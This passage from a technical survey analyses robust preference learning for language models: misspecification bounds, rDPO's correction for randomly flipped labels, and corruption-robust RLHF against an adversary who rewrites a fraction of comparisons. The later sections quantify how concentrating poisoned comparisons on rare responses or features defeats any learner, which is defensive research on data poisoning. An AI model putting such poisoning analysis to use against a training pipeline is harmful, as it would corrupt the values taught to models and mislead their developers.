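So the learner can keep losing about ε_max√d per round, up to a logarithmic factor, until it has tried about half of all responses. An algorithm that repeatedly computes a near-optimal design over the remaining candidates and discards the poor ones comes close to this limit. Its regret is of order √(dn log(nk)) + ε_max · n√d · log n.

When prompts change from round to round, LinUCB, a standard algorithm, can do much worse. It fits a linear reward and picks the response with the highest fitted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In an example with two features, each early prompt has a single response, with features (ε, 0) or (0, ε), and an error of size ε reverses the sign of its reward. The fitted weights therefore have the wrong signs, and the uncertainty bonus shrinks. Each later prompt has two responses, one with features (2, 1) and true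 reward 0.5 and one with reward 0. After enough early rounds, LinUCB always picks the response with reward 0 and loses 0.5 per round, however small ε is. A larger bonus brings the loss back to about ε√d per round, but setting it requires knowing ε.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) avoids LinUCB's bonus by choosing responses that balance a high fitted reward against good coverage. Its main theorem gives a regret per round of order √(D · squared regression error), where D = d for linear rewards. The paper extends this guarantee to uniform misspecification, and adding ε_max² to the regression error gives a permanent term of order ε_max√d per round. If the rewards pass through a link function, the factor √d is multiplied by the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic function, this ratio is 1/(4s), so it grows exponentially with the reward range, as the earlier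 factor 1/s does.

The most promising way to avoid the dimension factor is to assume extra structure in the reward, such as sparsity, where only a few of the d features matter. Dong and Yang proved in 2023 that when the number of relevant features is constant, a polynomial number of samples is enough for regret of order ε_max, according to Du, Yang and Wang (2025) in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*. Lattimore and colleagues had earlier been only "modestly optimistic" that sparsity would reduce the factor. Whether sparsity suits human preferences is an empirical question about the reward model's features.

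### What KL regularization changes

With the usual KL penalty, the natural loss is regularized regret, the shortfall in the penalized objective compared with the optimal regularized policy π_β. By the identity used to derive DPO, it equals β · KL(π̂‖π_β). Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound this quantity when the learner optimizes an estimate u that is nowhere below the true reward. Their proof gives

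β · KL(π̂‖π_β) ≤ E_π̂( (u − r*)² )/(2β).

The bound now depends on the square of the reward error, because a small error moves the regularized policy only slightly, and a small move near the optimum reduces the regularized objective only slightly. If u is within E of the true reward everywhere, adding the constant E to u leaves the policy unchanged and satisfies the condition, so the regularized regret is at most 2E²/β. For d = 100 and ε_max = 0.01, the optimal design gives E = 0.11. At β = 1 the bound is 0.024, far below the unregularized bound of 0.22. At β = 0.1 it is 0.24, which is no better than the unregularized bound.

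For online learning over T rounds, Hong and colleagues state a misspecification term of order Tε_max²/β, with no dimension factor. Their proof drops a factor when it moves between two definitions of uncertainty, and that factor contains Tε_max². Restoring it multiplies the term by the eluder dimension, which measures how long new observations can keep departing from what earlier ones predict. For linear rewards this gives about dTε_max²/β, up to logarithms. The hidden-response construction shows that some dependence on d is necessary. If β is a suitable fraction of the good response's reward, a learner that has not found that response loses more per round than any fixed multiple of ε_max²/β once d is large enough compared with (log k)².

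Regularized regret can also be small because regularization keeps the comparator close to π_ref. In the Kerdock example with a uniform π_ref and β = 1, the optimal regularized policy gives the good response a probability of only 0.13%. A learner that stays at π_ref has a regularized regret of 0.0003, but its ordinary regret against always giving the good response is almost 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal regularized policy gives the good response a probability of 91%, and the regularized regret of staying at π_ref rises to 0.24.

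## Random label flips at a known rate

The permanent errors so far came from a reward or policy class that was too small. Random label flips at a known rate ρ < 1/2 leave no such error, because they turn a true preference probability p into an observed probability q that the learner can convert back:

q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, builds this conversion into the DPO loss.

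### The corrected loss

Let z be the implicit reward of the response marked as better minus that of the other response. DPO's loss on the comparison is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and with the label reversed it would be ℓ(−z). rDPO uses a weighted sum A · ℓ(z) + B · ℓ(−z) whose average over the random flip equals the loss on the true label. Write z₀ for the value of z under the true label. The observed z is z₀ with probability 1 − ρ and −z₀ with probability ρ, so the weights must satisfy

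(1 − ρ)A + ρB = 1 and ρA + (1 − ρ)B = 0.

The first equation gives ℓ(z₀) a total weight of 1, and the second cancels ℓ(−z₀). The solution is A = (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) and B = −ρ/(1 − 2ρ), so the corrected loss is

ℓ̂(z) = ( (1 − ρ) · ℓ(z) − ρ · ℓ(−z) ) / (1 − 2ρ).

Averaging the rDPO loss over the flip shows that it is unbiased. The coefficient of ℓ(z₀) is ((1 − ρ)² − ρ²)/(1 − 2ρ) = 1, and the coefficient of ℓ(−z₀) is zero because its two contributions, −ρ(1 − ρ) and ρ(1 − ρ) before division by 1 − 2ρ, cancel. The calculation holds for every policy and does not use the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, rDPO therefore learns the same policy from flipped labels as DPO learns from clean ones. If the policy class is too small, rDPO's policy also depends on the comparison counts, as DPO's does.

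Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss has a simpler form:

ℓ̂(z) = ℓ(z) − z · ρ/(1 − 2ρ).

DPO's gradient on a comparison is proportional to σ(−z), which shrinks as the model assigns the label a higher probability. rDPO adds the constant ρ/(1 − 2ρ) to this factor, or 1/3 at ρ = 0.2. On a flipped label the added term pushes the model in the wrong direction, but flipped labels are the minority, and on average the gradient equals that of DPO on unflipped labels.

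The correction makes training noisier. For a given comparison, the random flip adds variance z² · ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)² to the loss, which is 0.44z² at ρ = 0.2 and 6z² at ρ = 0.4. The corrected loss also has no lower bound, so a model flexible enough to fit each label separately can reduce it indefinitely by making every z larger, including for flipped labels. The theorems assume bounded parameters, which rules this out.

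### Comparison with label smoothing

Practitioners had already tried label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. Its DPO version, which Mitchell called conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, minimizes

(1 − ρ) · ℓ(z) + ρ · ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ρz.

The smoothed loss differs from rDPO's only in having a plus sign instead of a minus sign and omitting the division. Its gradient weight is σ(−z) − ρ, so smoothing pulls rewards together, whereas rDPO pushes them apart. Smoothing can prevent overconfidence, but it does not correct for flipped labels. If a response wins a share q of the observed votes, smoothing fits a probability of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)q, which is the share it would win if someone flipped the labels a second time at the same rate.

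A third option is the exact likelihood of the noisy labels, with loss −log(ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(z)). Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average differs from the DPO loss on unflipped labels. But if the class contains the truth, the truth still minimizes the average loss, because this is then maximum likelihood under a correct model. The loss never exceeds −log ρ, which limits the influence of any one label, but it is not convex in z.

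### Regret bounds

The regret bound for rDPO covers log-linear policies with d features. The comparator is π_β, the optimal KL-regularized policy, which must itself be log-linear. Chowdhury and colleagues first bound the error in the parameters θ. Let Σ̂ be the average of vvᵀ over the compared pairs, where v is the difference between the two responses' features, let B bound the length of θ, and let s again be the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that the class allows. With high probability,

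‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ̂ + λI) ≤ constant × ( √(d/n) / (sβ(1 − 2ρ)) + B√λ ).

The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) arises because, before the division by 1 − 2ρ, flips multiply the curvature that pulls θ̂ towards the truth by 1 − 2ρ but leave the noise in the loss's gradient at its usual size.

The next step turns parameter error into regret, which requires coverage. Let κ_Π be the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space and all policies in the class, of the feature variance under the policy to the variance under π_ref. This is an all-policy version of the relative condition number. It is finite if the features vary in every direction under π_ref. The resulting regret is of order

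√κ_Π · ( √(d/n) / (sβ(1 − 2ρ)) + (d/n)^(1/4) ).

The second term dominates for large n, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. It comes from the regularizer λ. The proof requires Σ̂ + λI to be at least as large as the true covariance of feature differences. It therefore sets λ to about √(d/n), its bound on the sampling error of Σ̂, so √λ shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Chowdhury and colleagues can drop this term when Σ̂ is invertible.

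In their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO, Zhou and colleagues show that the slow rate is a product of the proof. They compare Σ̂ + λI with the true covariance up to a constant factor, which requires a λ of only about d/n. The same estimator then has regret of order

√κ_Π · B · √(d/n) / (s(1 − 2ρ)),

up to logarithms, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. All-policy coverage remains in the bound because rDPO has no pessimism.

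Zhou and colleagues remove that requirement in *SquareχPO*, which obtains the n^(−1/2) rate under the same random flips for general policy classes, with coverage of only the comparator. The method replaces the log loss with a squared error on labels coded as ±1 and multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ), and adds a pessimistic penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. By contrast, the original rDPO bound for neural-network policies contains a term that never vanishes. This term depends on the curvature of the network and is present even without flips (ρ = 0).

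### Why flips cost data but leave no permanent error

When the flip rate ρ is known, q determines p, so unlimited flipped labels contain the same information about the reward as unlimited unflipped ones. This is not true under Huber corruption.

Dividing by 1 − 2ρ magnifies the sampling error, so n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)² to keep the regret bound unchanged. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

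The factor compares two upper bounds, and the actual cost varies between pairs. If n people vote on the same pair, the corrected estimate of p has variance

( p(1 − p) + ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)² ) / n.

Without flips, only the first part is present. At ρ = 0.2, an evenly split pair needs 2.8 times as many votes for the same precision as it would without flips, as the theorem suggests. A pair with p = 0.8 needs 3.8 times as many, and one with p = 0.95 needs about 10 times as many. Votes on a lopsided pair would be nearly unanimous without flips, so flips account for most of the dissenting votes.

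### Randomized response

Random flips are mathematically the same as randomized response, the privacy scheme mentioned earlier, which began as a survey technique in 1965. Each labeller reports the true preference with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise, where ε is here the privacy parameter. Any report is then at most e^ε times as likely under one true preference as under the other. This property defines ε-local differential privacy, and it means a single report reveals little about the labeller.

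The flip rate is ρ = 1/(1 + e^ε), so a rate of 20% corresponds to ε = 1.39. Careless and deliberate flips at this rate produce the same distribution of labels, so every theorem about one applies to the other.

The privacy view also gives a shorter derivation of rDPO. The label y is 1 if a is recorded as the winner and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues replace y with (y − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), whose average is p. At ρ = 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 4/3 and a label of 0 becomes −1/3. Because the log loss is linear in the label, substituting these values gives the corrected loss.

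Zhou and colleagues also argue that no method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) when ε is at most 1, which corresponds to flip rates of 27% or more. Randomizing the labels shrinks the KL divergence between the datasets that two candidate rewards would produce by a factor of order ε², so telling the rewards apart takes correspondingly more labels. An adversary who also tampers with the labels does more damage after the deliberate flips than before them, because the correction magnifies the tampering.

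### A wrong flip rate

Suppose response a truly beats b with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39, and labels are flipped at rate ρ = 0.2. The observed share of votes for a is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. The table gives the result of each loss with unlimited votes.

| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.68 | 0.75 |
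| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| rDPO | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| rDPO | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Overestimating the rate by 0.1 causes a much larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. At an assumed rate of 0.32, the fitted probability reaches 1, and at that rate or higher the loss has no finite minimum.

A wrong rate is therefore a form of misspecification that more data does not correct. For a single pair, it changes the size of the estimated difference but not its sign. With several pairs, it can change the ranking, even if the reward class contains every function. For example, responses A, B, C and D might have true rewards of 5, 2.77, 1.39 and 0, with people comparing only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 20% of labels are flipped, A beats D in 79.6% of the observed labels instead of 99.3%. Without correction, the fit puts A 1.36 above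 D. It puts B 1.51 above D, by adding two steps of about 0.75, so the learner chooses B and has a regret of 2.23. This happens because flips at 20% prevent any directly observed difference from appearing larger than 1.39, which shrinks one large step more than two small ones. rDPO with an assumed rate of 0.1 still ranks B first, putting it 1.94 above D and A 1.90 above D. With the correct rate, it recovers all four rewards.

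Votes on one pair are not enough to estimate the flip rate, because a vote share of 68% fits both p = 0.68 without flips and p = 0.8 with 20% flips. Comparisons among three items can be enough under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose B wins 68% of the observed votes against C, C wins 68% against D, and B wins 76.5% against D. The reward difference between B and D must equal the sum of the differences between B and C and between C and D, and 0.2 is the only flip rate below 0.5 that satisfies this. But this estimate relies on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right. A departure from the model, or a reward class that is too small, could be mistaken for flips.

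Real flip rates may also differ between comparisons, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes rDPO and cDPO for applying one correction to all of them. Suppose two pairs both have p = 0.8, but one has 10% flips and the other 30%. If rDPO uses the correct average rate of 20% for both, it fits reward differences of 2.20 and 0.85, when both should be 1.39. The problem is different when an attacker chooses which comparisons to flip, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the pairs whose reversal could do the most damage.

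### Early experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO in 2024 on models that are very small by current standards. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large had to complete IMDb film reviews with positive text. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. DPO trained on unflipped labels also reached 0.99.

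This design suits rDPO particularly well. The classifier always preferred the response with the higher score, so p was 1 for every pair. With 40% flips, the expected loss is lowest at a reward difference of only 0.41 for plain DPO and 0.08 for smoothing at the same rate. For rDPO, the expected loss keeps falling as the difference grows, which is harmless when every label was certain before the flips.

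The correction also helped in the two-stage procedure, where the same loss trains a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with that model reached a mean reward of 0.94, compared with 0.78 without correction. Smoothing reached 0.87, so here it was better than no correction.

The other experiment added no flips to Anthropic's dialogue data, whose true flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. They then measured how much training improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. With Llama 2 7B, the improvement was 51% for rDPO, 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. With GPT-2 Large, it was 24%, 22% and 18%. The gains over DPO are modest, and because the true flip rate is unknown, they cannot show whether rDPO corrected actual labeling mistakes.

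A small test by Zhou and colleagues suggests another possible cause. They trained GPT-2 Large on synthetic financial advice in which the low-risk answer was always preferred. Under randomized response with 38% flips, rDPO beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons, against 60% for DPO. But rDPO also did better than DPO when privacy required no flips and they were added deliberately. Unbiasedness cannot explain this, since flipping labels and then correcting for the flips only adds noise. Zhou and colleagues compare the effect to the known benefits of label smoothing in classification and suspect that the noise limits overoptimization.

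### Results from October 2026

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) begins with simulations of linear rewards with 10 or 50 features, 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and flip rates of up to 40%. Each method's settings could be tuned on honest validation labels, which real applications often lack. The table gives the average error in the weights, relative to their true size.

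| Flip rate | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | Exact noisy likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In the first row, rDPO is less accurate than DPO because it assumes flips where there are none. In the other rows, rDPO is much more accurate, but only because it corrects the size of the weights. Averaged over the four positive flip rates, the angle between fitted and true weights was 0.383 radians for both methods. Luo and colleagues explain that random flips independent of the features shrink the fitted weights without changing their direction when the features are distributed symmetrically in all directions. For DPO, this shrinkage is equivalent to training with a larger β. The four responses in the earlier example lack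 this symmetry, which is why their ranking could change.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They flipped up to 30% of the labels and gave rDPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. The table shows average win rates over three runs after two passes through the data.

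| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO recovers part of what DPO loses, and smoothing makes the loss worse, as the theory predicts. The remaining decline of rDPO could be the cost in data. At a flip rate of 30%, 19,852 comparisons are worth about 3,200 honest ones by the factor (1 − 2ρ)². Comparing rDPO with DPO trained on that many honest comparisons would test this explanation. Training length matters too: after a single pass, rDPO and DPO were within about half a point of each other at every flip rate.

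The two best methods do not require ρ. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Neither method performs worse as the flip rate rises.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO probably do not succeed by finding the flips. Both beat DPO even without added flips, although UltraFeedback's own labels may contain mistakes. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped labels, yet its win rate matched RW-DPO's. RW-DPO was more selective, but it down-weighted only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it down-weighted were unflipped.

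One label per comparison contains too little information to do much better. Luo and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows the true reward difference Δ, and assigns a flip a prior probability of 50%, misjudges whether a label is flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This is 20% for a difference of 1.39. Identifying every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require reward differences of about log(20,000), or 10. At that difference, an unflipped label almost never favors the worse response.

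## An adversary who alters whole comparisons

The correction for random flips does not work under strong corruption. Mandal and colleagues study a severe form in which the adversary may rewrite both responses and the label. They state three regret bounds, each with a permanent term that grows with α at a different rate.

### Decisions over several steps

The setting has H steps instead of one. At each step the learner sees a state, such as the conversation so far, takes an action and moves to a new state. The whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. People compare two trajectories, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to the trajectories' total rewards.

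Both the rewards and the movement between states are linear in d known features φ(s, a) of a state and an action:

reward at step h = ⟨θ_h, φ(s, a)⟩ and P_h(s′|s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩.

The second condition makes the expected future reward of any policy linear in the same features. A learner can therefore plan by estimating d numbers per step, however many states there are. A trajectory has Hd features, one block of d for each step. With H = 1, the setting is the linear contextual bandit of the earlier sections.

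Mandal and colleagues first fit the reward weights using a method that limits the adversary's influence. They then pass the weights to a planner, an existing offline reinforcement learning method that searches for the best policy under those weights. The planner must also tolerate corruption, because altered trajectories misrepresent which states follow which actions. Here f denotes the planner's error in estimating the best achievable value.

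### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Trimmed maximum likelihood chooses the weights and a subset of (1 − α)n comparisons together to maximize the subset's likelihood. The exact optimum is hard to find in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the (1 − α)n comparisons most likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to those comparisons. It stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than α².

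Trimming works well against altered features. Suppose there is one feature and 1,000 comparisons. In 990 honest comparisons, the responses differ by 0.1 in the feature, and the response with more of it wins 62% of the time. The adversary replaces the other ten with pairs that differ by 1, in which the response with less of the feature always wins. The honest comparisons alone give a weight of 4.9. All 1,000 together give 1.5, because each altered pair has ten times the leverage of an honest one. At a weight of 1.5, each altered label has a probability of 18%, and each honest label has a probability of at least 46%. The next round therefore drops exactly the ten altered comparisons, and the weight returns to 4.9.

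Altered labels on ordinary pairs are harder to spot. Suppose the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs differ by 0.1 in the feature, and the honest labels favor the response with more of it in 620 pairs. The table shows the fitted weight when the adversary reverses ten labels and the learner trims ten.

| Labels | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Ten wins turned into losses | 4.47 | 4.73 |
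| Ten losses turned into wins | 5.32 | 5.60 |

Trimming always removes losses, because a loss is the less likely label on every pair. It moves the estimate closer to the truth in the second row and further from it in the other two.

If the adversary can choose features freely, altered comparisons may also look likely. Mandal and colleagues therefore use their robust covariance estimate to rescale the data so that every direction has about the same variance. They then filter out comparisons that inflate the variance in some direction before trimming.

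### Uniform coverage and a nearly linear rate

The first guarantee assumes uniform coverage, meaning that the feature differences in the honest data vary in every direction. Let L bound the length of a feature-difference vector. The mean squared difference must be at least ξL in each direction, with ξ ≥ 5α. With probability at least 1 − δ and enough data,

regret ≤ f + C₁ · 2√(Hd) · (α/ξ) · exp( 2L + √log(1/(2δα)) ),

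where C₁ is a constant. Under a similar coverage condition, the planner's error f is of order H³α/ξ.

The proof compares two effects on the fitted weights. If the weights are a distance D from the truth, the unaltered comparisons pull them back with a strength proportional to ξD. Altered or wrongly trimmed comparisons make up only a fraction of about α, so they can push the weights away with a strength of roughly α. The two effects balance when D is of order α/ξ.

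The rate is nearly linear rather than linear because exp(√log(1/α)) keeps growing as α shrinks, though more slowly than any power of 1/α. This factor may come from the proof technique. If the learner discards feature differences longer than L, altering a fraction α of the comparisons changes the average gradient of the log-loss by at most 2αL. A short calculation then gives an error linear in α even for ordinary maximum likelihood, provided ξ is large enough compared with αL. The theorem requires ξ ≥ 5α, so it does not cover the example in which trimming repaired the fit, where ξ is about 0.01 and α = 0.01.

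That condition is restrictive. If H = 1 and L = 1, the mean squared differences over all d directions add up to at most 1, so ξ is at most 1/d. Tolerating 1% corruption then requires d ≤ 20. At that corruption rate, with d = 20, ξ = 0.05, C₁ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the bound is about 180. The rewards of two responses can differ by at most 4.5, even with weights of the maximum permitted length, √20, so the bound is uninformative. The term falls below 4.5 only when the adversary alters fewer than about one comparison in 8,600.

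### The missing exponential factor

In their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO, Zhou and colleagues found an error in an earlier version of this proof. When measuring how strongly the honest comparisons pull the weights back, it used the largest slope of σ, 1/4, instead of the smallest. The regret bound therefore lacked the usual factor exponential in the reward range.

The July 2026 revision reverses the faulty inequality and adds the factor exp(2L) to the theorem and to its corollary for linear decision processes. The paper's summary table and its introductory list of results still omit this factor.

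The new factor is also too small in general. The revised proof assumes that reward differences are at most L, but L bounds only the features, and the algorithm allows weight vectors with norm up to √(Hd). Reward differences can therefore reach L√(Hd). With L = 1, H = 1 and d = 20, the smallest slope is 0.011, but the proof uses 0.034. The correct factor is about three times as large as exp(2L), and this gap grows exponentially with √d.

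### A wider confidence set

Uniform coverage is a strong assumption, because it requires variation even in directions that no good policy uses. The second guarantee replaces it with a finite relative condition number κ for the comparator. The fitted weights may then be far from the truth in poorly covered directions, so the learner turns to pessimism. Its confidence set contains all weights whose average log-likelihood on the corrupted data is at most

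6αH√d + 2(d/n) · log(Hn/δ)

below that of the fitted weights. The second part allows for sampling error and the first for the adversary. A single comparison can change the log-likelihood of one reward function relative to another by at most the largest possible reward difference, which is of order H√d. Altering a fraction α of the comparisons can therefore make the true weights look worse than the fitted ones by an amount of order αH√d.

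A tolerance in log-likelihood corresponds to a tolerance in squared probability error, and taking the square root turns α into √α. With perfect planning, the regret would be of order

(1/s) · √κ · √(αH) · d^(1/4),

plus a statistical term, where s is again the smallest slope of σ. The factor missing from the first guarantee appears openly in this one as 1/s.

The lemma behind the confidence set also holds for ordinary maximum likelihood on the corrupted data. Robustness at this stage therefore comes from the width of the set, and the learner could skip the trimming.

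### Why the planner's output changes the exponent

To plan pessimistically, the learner must search the confidence set. Let V(θ) be the value of the best policy when the weights are θ, minus the value of a reference policy under the same weights. Mandal and colleagues find the weights in the set that minimize V, then compute the best policy under those weights. For linear rewards, V is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, so the learner can approach the minimum by subgradient descent.

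The learner needs a slope to move downhill, but in the second guarantee the planner returns only values, each with an error of up to f. The learner therefore estimates the slope from the difference between the values at two nearby points. If the points are a distance m apart, the two errors can distort the slope by up to 2f/m. A larger m reduces this distortion but blurs the function, which adds an error proportional to m. The total error is smallest when m is proportional to √f, and it is then also proportional to √f.

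The planner's error f is of order √α when coverage is only partial, so the final rate is α^(1/4). With all constants set to one, taking the square root raises an error of f = 0.1 to 0.32. The search is also slow because it needs on the order of H^(3/2) · d⁵/α³ planner calls, or about three trillion for H = 1, d = 20 and α = 1%. The theorem also requires at least that many comparisons.

The third guarantee uses a new planner that also returns the average features of the policy it finds. These are the slope of the best policy's value, so the learner no longer has to estimate that slope from noisy values. The planner's error f now contributes 2f to the final bound instead of √f. When f is of order √α, so is the regret.

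The new planner works on the policy and the value function together, by gradient steps on a linear program. It replaces every average over the data with a robust mean, which limits the effect of altered samples. It needs a bounded generalized coverage ratio,

ν = m(π*)ᵀ Σ⁻² m(π*),

where m(π*) is the comparator's average feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the summed features of the two compared trajectories. This is an additional assumption, because the confidence set still needs a finite κ.

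The increase from f to √f is due to limits on computation. A learner with unlimited time could evaluate V on a fine grid over the confidence set and find the minimum to within about 2f, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with Hd.

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the problem largely disappears, because the learner can use the weights to find the best response to each prompt without the offline comparisons. If the prompts are trustworthy, f is essentially zero and the second theorem's bound is of order √α. Zhou and colleagues quote α^(1/4) for the one-step case, which is the rate with the general planner's error.

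All of these guarantees depend on linear rewards, because V may not be convex otherwise. Mandal and colleagues suggest that a planner by Ye and colleagues (2023), which weights samples by their uncertainty, could extend the first guarantee to more general function classes, but they know of no comparable planner for the weaker coverage conditions.

### A gap in the final step

The proofs of the second and third guarantees share a step that does not hold as written. It assumes that the best policy for the least favourable weights also has the best worst case, which is not always true.

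Suppose a prompt has three responses: the reference, with features (0, 0), A, with features (1, 0), and B, with features (0, 1). The data fix the first weight at 0.5 but leave the second anywhere between −1 and 1, because B is rare. The worst-case values are 0 for the reference, 0.5 for A and −1 for B, so a pessimistic learner should choose A.

The algorithm instead minimizes the value of the best response, which is 0.5 whenever the second weight is at most 0.5. A second weight of 0.501 nearly minimizes this value but makes B the best response. If the true second weight is −1, choosing B causes a regret of 1.5 against A, however well the data cover A. The proof fails because it uses the inequality min a − min b ≥ −min|a − b|, which is false for a(θ) = θ and b(θ) = 0 on the interval from −1 to 1.

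A standard fix from game theory is to choose randomly among the policies the planner returned during the search. In the example, the search soon lowers the second weight to 0.5 or below. The planner returns A from then on, so the random choice is almost always A. This fix suits the third guarantee, because each step there uses the average features of a policy the learner has. The second guarantee would need a further argument, because a slope estimated from values may not match any policy the planner returned. The first guarantee does not use this step.

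### The three rates compared

The table evaluates only the dependence on α, with every other constant set to one.

| Coverage assumption | Rate | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | α · exp(√log(1/α)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Relative condition number | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Relative condition number and generalized coverage ratio | √α | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At 1% corruption, the nearly linear rate is barely better than √α, which is 0.1, whereas an exactly linear rate would give 0.01. Above 1.8% corruption, the nearly linear rate is worse than √α.

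The size of the bounds also depends on their constants. For H = 1, the second bound contains the terms d√(κα)/s and d^(3/4) · (κα)^(1/4), and the third is of order νd^(3/2)√α. With d = 20 and the remaining constants still at one, the second bound is 5.0 and the third is 8.9 at 1% corruption. Both of these and the first bound exceed 4.5, the largest possible reward difference in the earlier calculation with 20 features.

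The coverage coefficients also differ in size. If there are ten equally likely responses, each with its own feature, and the comparator always chooses the same response, then κ is 5 and ν is about 23. At α = 1%, (κα)^(1/4) is 0.47 while ν√α is 2.3. Ignoring other constants, the third guarantee is better only when α is below about 0.002%.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound for data with numerical rewards. For linear decision processes with d features, any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order dHα. This holds even if the learner chooses the data distribution in advance, the adversary alters only the rewards, and the number of samples is unlimited.

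The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If each of d state-action pairs has its own feature, at least one pair accounts for at most 1/d of the data. An adversary who concentrates all the corruption on that pair can change a fraction dα of its rewards. With 50 equally common actions and α = 1%, this is half of one action's rewards, enough to move its average by 0.5. The learner cannot tell whether the action is 0.25 better or 0.25 worse than the best alternative, and will choose wrongly in one of the two cases. Once d reaches 1/α, the adversary can replace every observation of the action.

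Robust estimation of a single mean has no such dependence on dimension. Zhang and colleagues say the difference arises because the learner estimates d separate averages from one pooled dataset, and the adversary can attack the weakest one.

A similar argument applies to comparisons. Suppose 50 responses are equally common and all have the same reward except response a. About 4% of the comparisons pit a against another response, so an adversary with a budget of 1% can alter a quarter of them. Whether a truly wins 75% or 25% of these comparisons, the adversary can make it appear to win half. The true reward of a is higher than that of the others by log 3, about 1.1, in the first case and lower by the same amount in the second. Since the data look the same in both cases, every learner has an expected regret of at least 0.55 in one of them.

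For a response with a share p of the data, the relevant corruption level is therefore α/p rather than α. Sharing features across responses helps, because data about other responses then also counts as evidence, but the number of features, d, then matters in place of the number of responses. With 4,096 features, dα reaches 1 when the adversary alters one sample in 4,096, or about five in a dataset of 20,000.

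Under uniform coverage, algorithms nearly match this lower bound. Zhang and colleagues' own method works backwards from the last step and fits values by robust regression. Mandal and colleagues use it as the planner in their first two guarantees. The method's permanent error is of order H³α/ξ. In the best case ξ is about 1/d, which gives dα up to factors of H. The preference-based bound is larger by a factor of √d, in addition to the exponential factor.

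With partial coverage, the method's permanent error is of order √α, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether the gap between this and the linear lower bound can be closed. They compared two penalties that a pessimistic learner could use to allow for corruption. The first is proportional to α · √(φᵀΣ⁻²φ), where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the features in the data, and the second to √α · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). In a simulation with three features, a million samples and 1% corruption, neither penalty was tight at every level of coverage. The first was close to the greatest possible damage when the data covered all directions well, but it grew far beyond the actual damage as coverage of one direction vanished, while the second remained bounded.

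The first penalty uses the same squared inverse as the generalized coverage ratio ν, but it is linear in α. This suggests that the √α rate of the third preference-based guarantee can be improved, at least when the adversary does not alter the features.

### The learner must know the corruption level

Trimming and the wider confidence set both take α as an input. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can perform well on both uncorrupted and corrupted data unless it is given α.

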